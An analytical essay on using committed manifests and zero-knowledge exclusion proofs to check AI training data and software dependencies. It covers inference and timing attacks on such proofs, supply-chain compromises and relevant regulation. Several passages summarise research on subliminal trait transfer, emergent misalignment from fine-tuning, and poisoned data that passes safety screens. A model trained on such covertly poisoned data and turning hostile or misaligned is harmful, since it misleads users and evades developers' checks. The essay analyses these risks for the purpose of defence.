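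A competitor searching for datasets and base models has far fewer names to try than someone searching for phone numbers on WhatsApp, and the results stay accurate longer. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that about half the phone numbers in a 2021 leak of Facebook data were still active on WhatsApp. But a released model's manifest never changes, so whatever a competitor learns about that version remains true.

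The search misses ingredients without a public name, such as the developer's own records. Licensed collections are at greater risk. If a publisher sells archives under catalogue numbers and the agreed naming scheme uses those numbers, a competitor can test the whole catalogue. The developer could list such a collection under a random label, but a verifier that needed to ask about it after a data breach wouldn't know the label. Using hashes as names doesn't help either if the competitor has a copy of the data, because it can compute the same hashes and ask about them.

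### Pooled answers and successive versions

Nguyen and colleagues argue that no single customer of TrustBOM can reconstruct the whole list, because each asks only about its own concerns. That holds only if customers don't share their answers, and the paper's threat model assumes that they won't try to infer more. Competitors who buy the same product have a reason to try. They can share answers without trusting one another, because anyone can check a TrustBOM proof, or one from a zero-knowledge set, against the published commitment. If 100 customers may each ask about 50 names a month, together they can test all 97,940 models in about 20 months.

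New releases speed up this leakage. Each version has its own commitment, but most components carry over, so an answer about an earlier version is good evidence about the current one. If a developer allows each customer 50 questions per release and releases a new version every week, a single customer can get 2,600 answers a year about nearly the same manifest.

Comparing versions also shows what the developer has changed. If a collection was absent in May and present in June, a competitor knows roughly when the developer started using it. Nguyen and colleagues write that a software company's adoption of a toolkit for another cloud platform may point to a migration, and that packages for translating an interface may point to new markets. In a model for discharge letters, a newly added corpus of German clinical notes would show competitors where the developer plans to sell next.

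### Response times and proof sizes

The developer's response time can reveal information that the proof hides. zkSBOM takes longer per proof when the list is longer, so a customer could estimate the list's size by sending many queries and averaging the delays, even if the cryptography hid the size perfectly.

TrustBOM is meant to hide which flagged package in a batch caused a "no", but the customer can work it out from how long the program takes. The program checks the packages one after another and stops at the first one that fails. Each check takes about 0.9 seconds, so if a customer sends a batch of 200 and the 60th package is the first one present, the program should finish in about 54 seconds instead of 179.

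Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding configurable delays to stop timing attacks. Delays alone wouldn't be enough here, because the proof also grows by about 0.1 MB for each package checked. A proof of roughly 6 MB instead of 21 MB would reveal the same package that the timing would. The program should always check the whole batch, even after it has found a match. This would add a little computing time for the developer and no burden for the customer.

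Generating a perfectly zero-knowledge proof can still leak private information. *ZKCache* (2026) points out that the zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the messages the prover sends, and that the timing and memory use of the proving software can vary with the secret. Its attack targets proofs about neural networks by monitoring a processor's cache. A developer who generates manifest proofs on a rented machine shared with other customers should expect a similar risk.

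### Clues from the model itself

Adhikesaven and colleagues cite several methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour. A customer that holds the weights can probably identify a public base model this way, so the developer gains little by hiding it. Sorger and colleagues' assumption that a customer can't identify components by examining the product is therefore doubtful for a model.

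The tokenizer also gives clues about the training data, and developers often publish it even when they keep the weights private. A common way to build one is to start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a body of text, so the order of the merges preserves information about that text. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes an earlier method that compares the merges with candidate corpora, which gives only rough estimates of the shares of different languages, subjects or sources. But a single unusual token can point to a specific source. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

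Sometimes a model's answers are enough to reveal some of its training data. Hong and colleagues describe how Anthropic found an early version of Claude 4 repeating false statements that Claude 3 had made up. The company had accidentally collected Claude 3's output from the web and trained on it.

Most of these clues are uncertain on their own, but a competitor can combine them with exclusion and inclusion proofs, which are exact. The competitor can use a tokenizer or a membership-inference test to narrow a million possible datasets to a hundred likely ones, then request proofs for those hundred. A query limit that prevents someone from checking all million datasets may still allow this.

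### What the defences cost the verifier

The obvious defence is to limit the number of questions. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) mentions a limit of 15 database queries a day as an example. If each question covers one name, that would stop a lone competitor from searching a large registry, but it would also hinder the hospital. Checking a single vulnerability with eleven affected package identifiers would use most of a day's allowance, and checking the hashes of all 200,000 notes in X would take more than 36 years.

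The developer could count each list as one question and return a single yes or no for all of it, as TrustBOM does. The hospital could then ask about all of X at once, but it would no longer learn which item matched. It may not need to if all the items belong to the same hazard. But if customers can write their own lists, they can search much faster. A competitor could find the base model among 97,940 names in seventeen questions by asking whether any of the first half is present, then splitting the half that contains the match, and so on.

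| What the developer allows | Longest time to find the base model among 97,940 names |
|---|---|
| Unlimited questions, at zkSBOM's rate | 39 seconds |
| Unlimited questions, at TrustBOM's rate | 24.5 hours |
| 15 names a day for one customer | 18 years |
| 15 names a day for each of 100 customers who pool their answers | 65 days |
| 15 lists a day, written by the customer, with one yes or no for each | 2 days |

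The same approach can find several entries. Isolating one match among a million names takes 20 questions, and one more shows whether any matches remain. A competitor could find the 13 base-model and dataset entries in the hospital example with at most 274 questions, which would take up to 19 days at 15 questions a day.

Giving the number of matches instead of a yes or no makes the search even easier. Jiang and colleagues studied private set intersection protocols that reveal only how many entries two lists share. In one of their examples, the attacker has a list of eight people, knows from a first query that three of them are on the other list, and has one query left. Asking about four people settles the status of 0.57 people on average, while asking about two settles 0.93. Their algorithm calculates the best group size at each step to get the most out of a few queries.

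They also discuss protocols that add random noise to the count or report it only above a threshold. Noise would defeat the purpose of an exclusion proof, since the hospital couldn't tell zero matches from one. A threshold makes some sense for individual notes, because the developer could prove that fewer than 100 of the 200,000 notes in X match its data, which would allow for a few accidental matches between standard letters. But the hospital would miss any use of X below that level, and a threshold wouldn't work for dataset names, where a single match matters.

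Requiring customers to identify themselves lets the developer enforce limits and cut off anyone who abuses the system. Sorger and colleagues assume such checks, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend them, along with monitoring for unusual patterns and having a person review requests. But WhatsApp also required registered accounts, and five were enough to search the world's phone numbers. Requiring identification also excludes patients, journalists and researchers who aren't customers, and unless the protocol hides the question, the developer learns which hazards each hospital is worried about.

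Fixed public lists give the developer better protection. A curator publishes each version of a hazard list, and the developer publishes one answer, with proofs, for each version. Customers gain nothing by pooling their answers, because they all have the same one. They also can't find a component by repeatedly halving the list they ask about, or measure response times. The hospital doesn't have to reveal its own concerns, but it can't ask about a hazard until the curator adds it.

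Some information still leaks when the list changes. If version 42 adds only X and the developer can answer "none" for version 41 but not for version 42, everyone learns that the developer used X. The hospital wanted to know this, but a competitor could also submit a harmless dataset to the curator just to see how the developer's answer changes. This gives the curator another reason to demand evidence before adding an entry. Adding entries in monthly batches would hide which one changed the answer, but could delay an entry by up to a month. A contract could combine the two approaches, with fixed lists for routine checks and perhaps 20 urgent questions a year about hazards that a recognised authority has just announced.

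The developer can also pad its answers by sending every reply at a set time and making every proof the same size. The hospital then gets slower answers and larger downloads. Padding hides timing and size, but it doesn't limit what a competitor can infer from the answers themselves.

To hide that as well, a developer might add decoys to the manifest, such as popular datasets it never used. Neither a competitor nor the hospital could tell the decoys from real entries. The hospital would get a valid inclusion proof for a decoy and might reject a clean product because of it.

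## What absence from the manifest shows about the model

If the manifest is true and complete, the commitment belongs to the hospital's model, and the exclusion proof for X passes, then the hospital knows that the developer did not use X. If using X would have been wrong in itself, for instance because nobody had permission to release the notes, this mostly resolves the hospital's concern. But if the hospital fears that the model will reproduce patients' details or write unsafe letters, the proof rules out only one possible cause, and the model can have the same fault without X.

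Rules about suppliers and licences are easier to check against a manifest because they concern what went into the model rather than how it behaves. If a hospital may not buy anything built on a certain company's base models, a manifest with the model's full ancestry is enough to check compliance. Similarly, a developer that trains on an unlicensed dataset breaches the publisher's terms even if the model never repeats a word of it. The hospital should still decide whether its rule covers text that a barred model wrote, because a developer can train on that text without using the barred model's weights.

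### Known illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, LAION's database was a source for image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse images. The Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally validated, according to 404 Media.

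LAION, the non-profit that built the index, withdrew it and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. Its filters had missed these links in the original. For the new version, LAION (2024) compared hashes of the indexed images and links with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and 3,114 from Stanford, so its staff did not have to open suspect images. It removed 2,236 links, and 5.53 billion entries remained after further filtering.

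A developer that trained only on Re-LAION-5B can therefore say that its data contains no link those organisations had identified by July 2024, but it can't rule out images that nobody had identified by then.

Even for known images, the result depended heavily on which list LAION used. The 16.2 million hashes produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links were found only through Stanford's far shorter list. One likely reason is that LAION looked for exact matches, while Stanford also used perceptual hashes and analysed the images themselves. A developer could have proved that its data matched none of the 16.2 million hashes and still had nearly half of the links in it.

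LAION also removed entries that had both suspicious keywords and a very high score from an automatic classifier of unsafe content, in order to catch images that were on no list. This removed about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 times the number of links that matched a hash. A manifest can record that the developer applied such a filter, but a query about particular images can't show how well it worked.

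Finding LAION-5B on a manifest doesn't prove that the model was trained on flagged images. The dataset is an index of links, and LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 flagged links were probably already dead in December 2023. A developer that downloaded the images in 2022 may have received pictures that a developer using the same index two years later did not. Both manifests would name the same dataset, but hashes of the downloaded files would distinguish them.

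The release also shows a way to clean data without circulating a dangerous list. A developer with an older dataset derived from LAION-5B can compare it with the new index and delete whatever the new index lacks. The deletions include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal. A curator could similarly pad a secret hazard list with harmless entries, but developers would then fail exclusion checks because of those entries.

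A model trained without any known illegal images may still be able to produce abusive ones by combining what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary photos of children. Until the Stanford report, according to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers thought image generators produced such images only in this way. Training on LAION's stricter version, which also drops most adult content and removes about 176 million entries in all, probably makes this harder, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether it can still produce them.

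### A package that was malicious for two and a half hours

A compromised package seems like an ideal case for an exclusion proof, because its name and version number identify the malicious code exactly. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to AI models. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) identifies them as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between their upload and the registry's quarantine.

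The hospital needs two exclusion proofs, one for `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7` and one for `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8`. Asking about LiteLLM without a version would be useless, since people install the package 15 to 20 million times in a normal week and nearly all of those copies are harmless. The manifest must also record the version that the build installed. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Those were the installations at risk, and Trivy and Syft can leave them out of an SBOM.

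If the manifest is correct, the two proofs show that the product does not contain the malicious code, but not that the developer escaped the attack. The code ran during installation and sent the machine's credentials to the attackers. An engineer could have installed version 1.82.8 that afternoon, replaced it the next day and shipped a clean product a month later. Both exclusion proofs would pass, but the attackers might still have a password to the server where the developer keeps its training data or weights.

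Attackers got into LiteLLM with a token stolen through a compromised copy of Trivy, a tool that many developers use to write their SBOMs. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March through npm packages to LiteLLM five days later. A scanner that only inspects a build leaves nothing in the finished product, so it wouldn't normally appear in the manifest. A hospital that wants to know about such tools has to ask for a separate list of what ran in the build.

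Five weeks later, the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, found credential-stealing code in two of its releases. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) advises anyone who installed them to assume that the whole environment may be compromised, replace every exposed credential, rebuild from a clean state and check the logs. The advisory's text identifies the releases as versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, but its list of affected versions includes only 2.6.3. A customer that built its query from the list would check only for 2.6.3 and could receive a valid exclusion proof while the developer was using 2.6.2.

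### Text that a model completes after its removal

Suppose the hospital asked about X because it doesn't want a model that recites patients' notes. A common test is to give the model the beginning of a text and see whether it produces the rest word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) examines the results of this test when the text is absent from the training data.

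Researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. For each training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced exactly the next 25. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

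They then tried stricter deletion settings. The strictest removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one on the list, which eliminated about 31% of the training data. About 1% of the passages still survived.

Boilerplate helps explain the 40% figure. Many of the surviving passages were standard text, such as a study site's citation format or a genealogy site's page with a different surname filled in. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to a random selection of these passages and found near-duplicates every time. After the strictest deletion, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages and another model, also found that much of the memorised text was software licences and similar boilerplate.

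The hospital should therefore choose its test passage carefully. Completing a standard phrase proves nothing because the model could have guessed it, but a sentence that combines an unusual diagnosis with a particular date and drug dose is much harder to guess. If the model completes that sentence despite a valid proof that X was excluded, the most likely explanation is that the training data included a renamed copy or near-duplicate of X, and the hospital should ask the developer to look for one.

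A dishonest developer can also deliberately train a model to reproduce a text that is absent from its training data. Liu and colleagues took short texts too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing tokens at random or flipping the case of letters. They then fine-tuned existing models on the damaged versions alone. Several models produced the original text exactly or almost exactly, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters whose training copies had lost half their tokens. Larger models generally did better.

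The developer in such a case could list the damaged dataset honestly and still prove that the original documents were absent. Their hashes would not match any in the dataset, and a check for shared runs of words would find few. Liu and colleagues think even a person reading the training data could miss it.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In those experiments, the training data at least resembled the model's output. Behaviour can be much harder to trace to its source. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something, such as cats. They then had the teacher continue number sequences, and its continuations never mentioned cats. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers, it sometimes picked up the obsession, naming cats as its favourite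 animal and enthusing about them.

They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another group reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models. Researchers still dispute how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. That explanation concerns open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If it is right, developers who train all of a model's weights have less to worry about, but LoRA is common enough that the problem still matters.

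A manifest for the student would list a base model and a file of numbers. No sensible hazard list would contain that file, so every exclusion proof would pass. The developer could add an entry for the model that generated the data, which would let a verifier rule out known bad teachers. But this teacher was an ordinary model with one extra instruction, so the entry would have to cover the instruction too.

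The content of a dataset can also be a poor guide to the behaviour it causes. Earlier work found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment also spread beyond the training topic under several other training conditions. Someone who saw insecure code on a manifest might expect the model to write bad code, but probably wouldn't expect it to be hostile in general conversation.

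Hazard lists also depend on somebody recognising the data as harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a stress test at Anthropic, showed that data can pass a safety screen similar to one the company uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. A curator who relied on such a screen would have had no reason to flag the data. The production screen is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models.

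### Removing a whole subject from the data

Developers sometimes exclude data to keep a model from learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology that could help someone cause harm. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on the full data and some on filtered versions, using 550 billion tokens for each.

The filter started with a list of technical terms. The stricter of its two versions dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed such documents in the final training phase and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

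The filtered models scored at about chance level on one of two sets of questions about the removed subject, and clearly below the unfiltered model on the other. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over 10,000 steps, but the filtered models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

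Actually excluding flagged data from training can limit what a model knows, and the limit is hard to undo. But that limit fails when the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, those models answered about as readily as unfiltered ones, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. No combination of defences they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Their models are small by current standards, and they tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for a model that can work through a long project.

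Filtering seems much less effective at controlling how a model behaves than at removing what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that developers can filter out precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular documents. Their hypothesis fits both sets of results. If it is right, a proof that a model's training data excluded a toxic dataset isn't clearly good news.

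The ordinary exclusion proof is poorly suited even to the successful case. O'Brien and colleagues removed millions of documents because of their content, and those documents are not on any hazard list. Proving that 20,000 known papers are absent would provide little evidence that the rest are absent too. The developer would instead have to prove that every document in the manifest passes the filter.

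An auditor with access to the data could check this by running the filter again. A zero-knowledge version may also be feasible, because the stricter filter only searches for words on a list. If a token averages four bytes, the training text comes to about 2.2 terabytes. Hashing that much text at the speed of TrustBOM's prover would take nearly two years on one L4 GPU. Spread over many rented machines, the same work would cost about $12,000. The word search would add to the time and cost, and the largest models train on far more text.

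### Why the manifest is still worth having

For a hospital deciding whether a model writes safe letters, testing the finished model matters more than checking its components, since no list of datasets can replace reading a few thousand of its letters. But tests find only the faults that someone thought to look for, and they seldom show where a fault came from.

Suppose that after a year of using the model, the hospital notices an outdated drug dose in some of the letters. The error could come from the base model, one of the developer's 12 datasets or the hospital's own templates. With a committed manifest, the hospital can ask about known sources of the old dose one at a time, and each exclusion proof rules out a possible source. The experiments by Liu and colleagues support this use but also show its limits. Deleting exact copies stopped about 60% of the completions, and the strictest deletion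 stopped 99%, so most of them depended on particular text or something close to it.

A manifest also lets people act on discoveries made after the model's release. If researchers find next year that a popular file of synthetic data passes on an unwanted trait, a curator can add the file to a hazard list, and every developer that has committed to a manifest can show whether its existing models used it. A behavioural test run at the time of purchase would not help if nobody knew to look for the trait. The answers also help with cleanup. A developer whose manifest contains LAION-5B knows to check for harmful images and delete them, whether or not its model has ever produced one.

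Liability often doesn't depend on predicting the model's behaviour. A publisher whose dataset a developer took without permission has to show that the developer used it, and an inclusion proof does that. If the developer gave the hospital an exclusion proof and an audit later finds X in the training logs, the signed commitment proves what the developer claimed and when. An injured patient would have a harder case, because showing that X was in the model doesn't show that X caused the harmful letter. Knowing the model's components would still help both sides decide what to test, for example by training a smaller model with and without the suspect data.

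| Hazard | What an exclusion proof shows, if the manifest is true | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised package | The product does not contain the named versions | Check build tools and developers' machines; replace credentials; review logs |
| Barred supplier's base model | The model does not descend from it, as far as the recorded ancestry goes | Look for training data that the barred model wrote |
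| Unlicensed or private dataset | The developer did not use it under any listed name or hash | Try to make the model complete passages that it could not guess |
| Known illegal images | No exact copy of an image on that version of the list | Repeat with newer lists and perceptual hashes; have an authorised body test what the model can produce |
| Dangerous knowledge | The named documents are absent | Rerun the content filter; question the model after fine-tuning and with relevant passages supplied |
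| Unwanted behaviour | The data flagged so far is absent | Test behaviour on unrelated subjects, before purchase and during use |

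## Using such proofs in regulation and procurement

A hospital can require an exclusion proof in any contract the developer will sign, but whether that proof also satisfies a legal duty depends on the law. Four sets of rules cover what a developer must disclose about a product's components, and none requires an exclusion proof.

| Rule | What the developer must disclose | To whom | Level of detail | Would an exclusion proof count? |
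|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of a general-purpose model's training content | The public | Names of the largest public datasets and most-used web domains; general descriptions of most other data | No, but it could answer questions about sources too small to list |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of a generative AI system's training data | The public | Twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets | No |
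| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An SBOM in the product's technical documentation | Market authorities that request it | At least the top-level dependencies | Not for the authorities, but it would help customers, who have no right to the SBOM |
| US defence ban on DeepSeek and others | Usually a statement that the supplier complies | The agency buying the product | Yes or no | Possibly, as evidence for the statement |

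### Public summaries under the EU AI Act

Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is open source. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

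- For public datasets, the developer names and links to each "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (such as text or images) used in training. A general description covers the rest.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only that it has some and whether this is text, images or another type.
- For other private datasets from third parties, it gives names only if they are already publicly known.
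- For websites it scraped, it lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- For text that other models wrote, it names any general-purpose models on the market that it used.

A dataset like X would rarely be large enough that a developer had to name it. Suppose its 200,000 notes average 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. If a base model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, its developer would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens, 3,000 times the size of X. A summary can also follow the rules closely but reveal little. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gave an A for usefulness to the summary of Bria 3.2, a model trained only on licensed data. The template requires relatively little information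 about such data.

An exclusion proof could cover sources that the summary leaves out, but it can't replace the summary, because the developer has to name its main sources. The Commission already recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used a website that isn't on the published list. Answering is voluntary, and the rights holder has to take the developer's word. If a crawl covered 10 million domains, a large developer would list a million of them and a small one only a thousand, so many requests would concern unlisted domains. An exclusion proof for `domain:example.com` would at least give the rights holder an answer that the developer couldn't later change.

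The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a developer filled in the template correctly. But the Commission says the office won't check whether specific content went into a model, so rights holders can't rely on it for that.

Customers can also use the summary to test a hidden manifest. Once a developer has publicly named a dataset or domain, an inclusion proof for it reveals almost nothing new, so the hospital can request one for every source in the summary. If the developer can't provide one, the manifest is incomplete, the summary is wrong, or the two use different names for the same source.

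Few companies had published a summary by January 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

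The duty probably falls on the maker of the hospital's base model, not on the company that adapted it to write discharge letters. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can now complain to the Commission if its maker's documentation falls short, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese outlet Yicai (高, 2026). A successful complaint might let the adapting company replace an `unknown:training-data` entry with real ones.

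### California's AB 2013 and the trade-secret challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers to post a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system released to the public there since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights. The law also covers companies that substantially modify a model, for instance by fine-tuning it, and does not exempt small ones. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably sue violators under its general unfair competition law.

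The main dispute is over how much detail "high-level summary" requires. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators chose this phrase to replace a stricter requirement to describe each dataset, because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published only broad categories of data. An exclusion proof wouldn't satisfy the law, which requires developers to disclose sources. But it would help a hospital that reads "publicly available information" in a summary and still doesn't know whether the developer used X.

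xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company also argues that the law violates its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. As the law firm Jones Walker points out, the judge didn't rule that the law is constitutional, only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

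According to Popular AI, xAI is asking for strict scrutiny, a test under which the law stands only if it serves a compelling interest and goes no further than that interest requires. A company could then argue that the state should settle for exclusion proofs, which give truthful answers to specific questions and reveal less than the summaries. That argument seems fairly weak, because California defends the summaries as a way for people to compare systems and judge where biases might come from, which they can't do by asking about one dataset at a time.

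### SBOMs under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. They don't have to publish it, but market authorities can demand to see it. Under the text adopted in 2024, this duty applies from December 2027.

Exclusion proofs fit this law better than the two laws on training data, because manufacturers must write the list but customers have no right to read it. A manufacturer could commit to the SBOM it keeps for the authorities and answer customers' questions from the same list. An authority that later demanded the SBOM could check it against the commitment.

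However, the Act only requires an SBOM to list top-level dependencies, and Log4j often enters a product as a dependency of another package. A manufacturer could comply with the Act and validly prove that its SBOM excludes a flawed version of Log4j, even though its product contains that version. Customers should insist that the committed SBOM include transitive dependencies. They should also ask for a separate data list, since an SBOM written to comply with the Act would normally leave out datasets such as X.

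### US bans on named suppliers

Whether a system complies with a ban on a particular supplier is a yes-or-no question, much like the one an exclusion proof answers. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to keep its systems free of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its backer High-Flyer, and some other companies.

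Agencies usually rely on the supplier's own statement that it complies with such a ban. Under the rules for an older ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it uses, which need not include an audit. An exclusion proof would add useful evidence, because the contractor couldn't quietly change the list afterwards. The agency would still want the signed statement, since the False Claims Act lets the government seek triple damages from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment.

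Because the ban names companies and a manifest lists particular models, the developer can add an entry to the manifest for the maker of every model in the ancestry, such as `maker:deepseek-ai`. A single exclusion proof then covers all of a banned company's models, including ones the agency has never heard of.

The agency also has to decide whether the ban covers models trained on text generated by a DeepSeek model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on the output of its R1 model. A US company could also fine-tune Llama on R1's output. The weights would then descend only from Llama, and an exclusion proof for `maker:deepseek-ai` would pass unless the manifest also listed the makers of models that generated training data. If the company offers the result in the EU as a general-purpose model, it has to name R1 in its public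 summary, where the US agency can look it up.

### Comparing proofs with a confidential audit

A confidential audit is much simpler than a cryptographic proof. An auditor reads the manifest under a confidentiality agreement, compares it with the hazard list and reports any matches. The auditor may also recognise a renamed copy of a flagged component. If one customer wants to check one list on one date, a proof adds little to the auditor's report. The hospital needs an audit anyway to find out whether the manifest is complete, so a proof is worth producing only if it remains useful after the audit.

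Suppose an auditor compares the manifest with the training records in January and signs a statement that includes the published commitment. In March, the publisher of component X withdraws it. An ordinary audit report wouldn't mention X, because nobody had flagged it in January, so the auditor would need access to the records again. With a signed commitment, the developer can send an exclusion proof for X, and the January audit is still evidence that the manifest matches the training records. If 100 customers each check a hazard list that changes every month, they need 1,200 responses a year, and the developer can produce them all from the same audit without giving anyone access to the records again.

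An auditor could achieve much the same as exclusion proofs by keeping a copy of the manifest and answering customers' questions. It could also look for near-duplicates, which proofs often miss. But customers would have to trust every answer from a firm that the developer pays, and one break-in at the auditor could expose the manifests of all its clients. Customers would also lose their source of answers if the auditor closed. It probably makes sense to use proofs for routine questions and an auditor for disputes and questions about similar data.

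### Finding problems that nobody has flagged

An exclusion proof can show that a known hazard is absent, but many supporters of disclosure laws want to discover unknown ones. The law firm Slaughter and May writes that rights holders have long pushed for transparency to identify where developers used their works. The Knight Institute argues in its brief in the California case (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026) that large technology companies act as gatekeepers of information about their AI systems. Developers would keep that role if they answered only yes-or-no questions about a hidden list.

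If developers moved to private data and hidden manifests, curators would find fewer problems to add to their hazard lists, and a clean set of exclusion proofs would mean less. Stanford researchers were able to find links to illegal images in LAION-5B because LAION had published the whole index. If a company had kept the same index private, it could have answered every question truthfully for years without anyone knowing which links to ask about.

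The objection is weaker for rights holders, because they know their own works. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. The summary California requires may identify a dataset and a collection period, but it doesn't have to include a searchable list of works. If the developer had committed to a hash of every image, the illustrator could ask about that specific drawing. But the check would miss a resized copy, and an illustrator who isn't a customer would need a legal right to ask.

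The Commission also wants summaries to help businesses judge how diverse a model's training data is and to help researchers study the model's limitations. Knowing that a few named datasets are absent helps neither group much. Regulators should therefore accept exclusion proofs only as a supplement to public summaries.

### A proposal for sharing vulnerability data with government

In July 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute, published *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a memo urging the US government to adopt the technology. One of the memo's three authors works for VIA, the company that built the proof system it describes. FDD says it reached its conclusions independently and doesn't endorse VIA.

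The memo is about critical infrastructure, not AI models. Pipeline companies and similar operators are reluctant to give the government their vulnerability scans, because hackers could steal the scans, courts could demand them and regulators could use them against the company. FDD proposes that operators keep their scans and prove only which flaws on a list of known ones are present. Its pilot used scans from three of VIA's customers, which stood in for oil and gas companies, and checked for 38 flaws. The three customers had 24, 22 and 21 of them, and ten were present in all three.

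FDD acted as the government, but VIA supplied the scans, generated the proofs and, according to the memo's step-by-step account, checked them before passing on the results. A real agency would have to check the proofs itself, or it would be trusting the company. The memo also overstates one finding. It says that no single flaw had been fixed by all three operators, but its table lists four flaws that none of them had. They may have fixed those flaws or never installed the software, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which.

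FDD acknowledges the main weakness, which is that an operator can leave part of its network out of the scan, just as a developer can leave X off its manifest. Without outside rules about what to include, the result is what FDD calls "cryptographically certified self-attestation".

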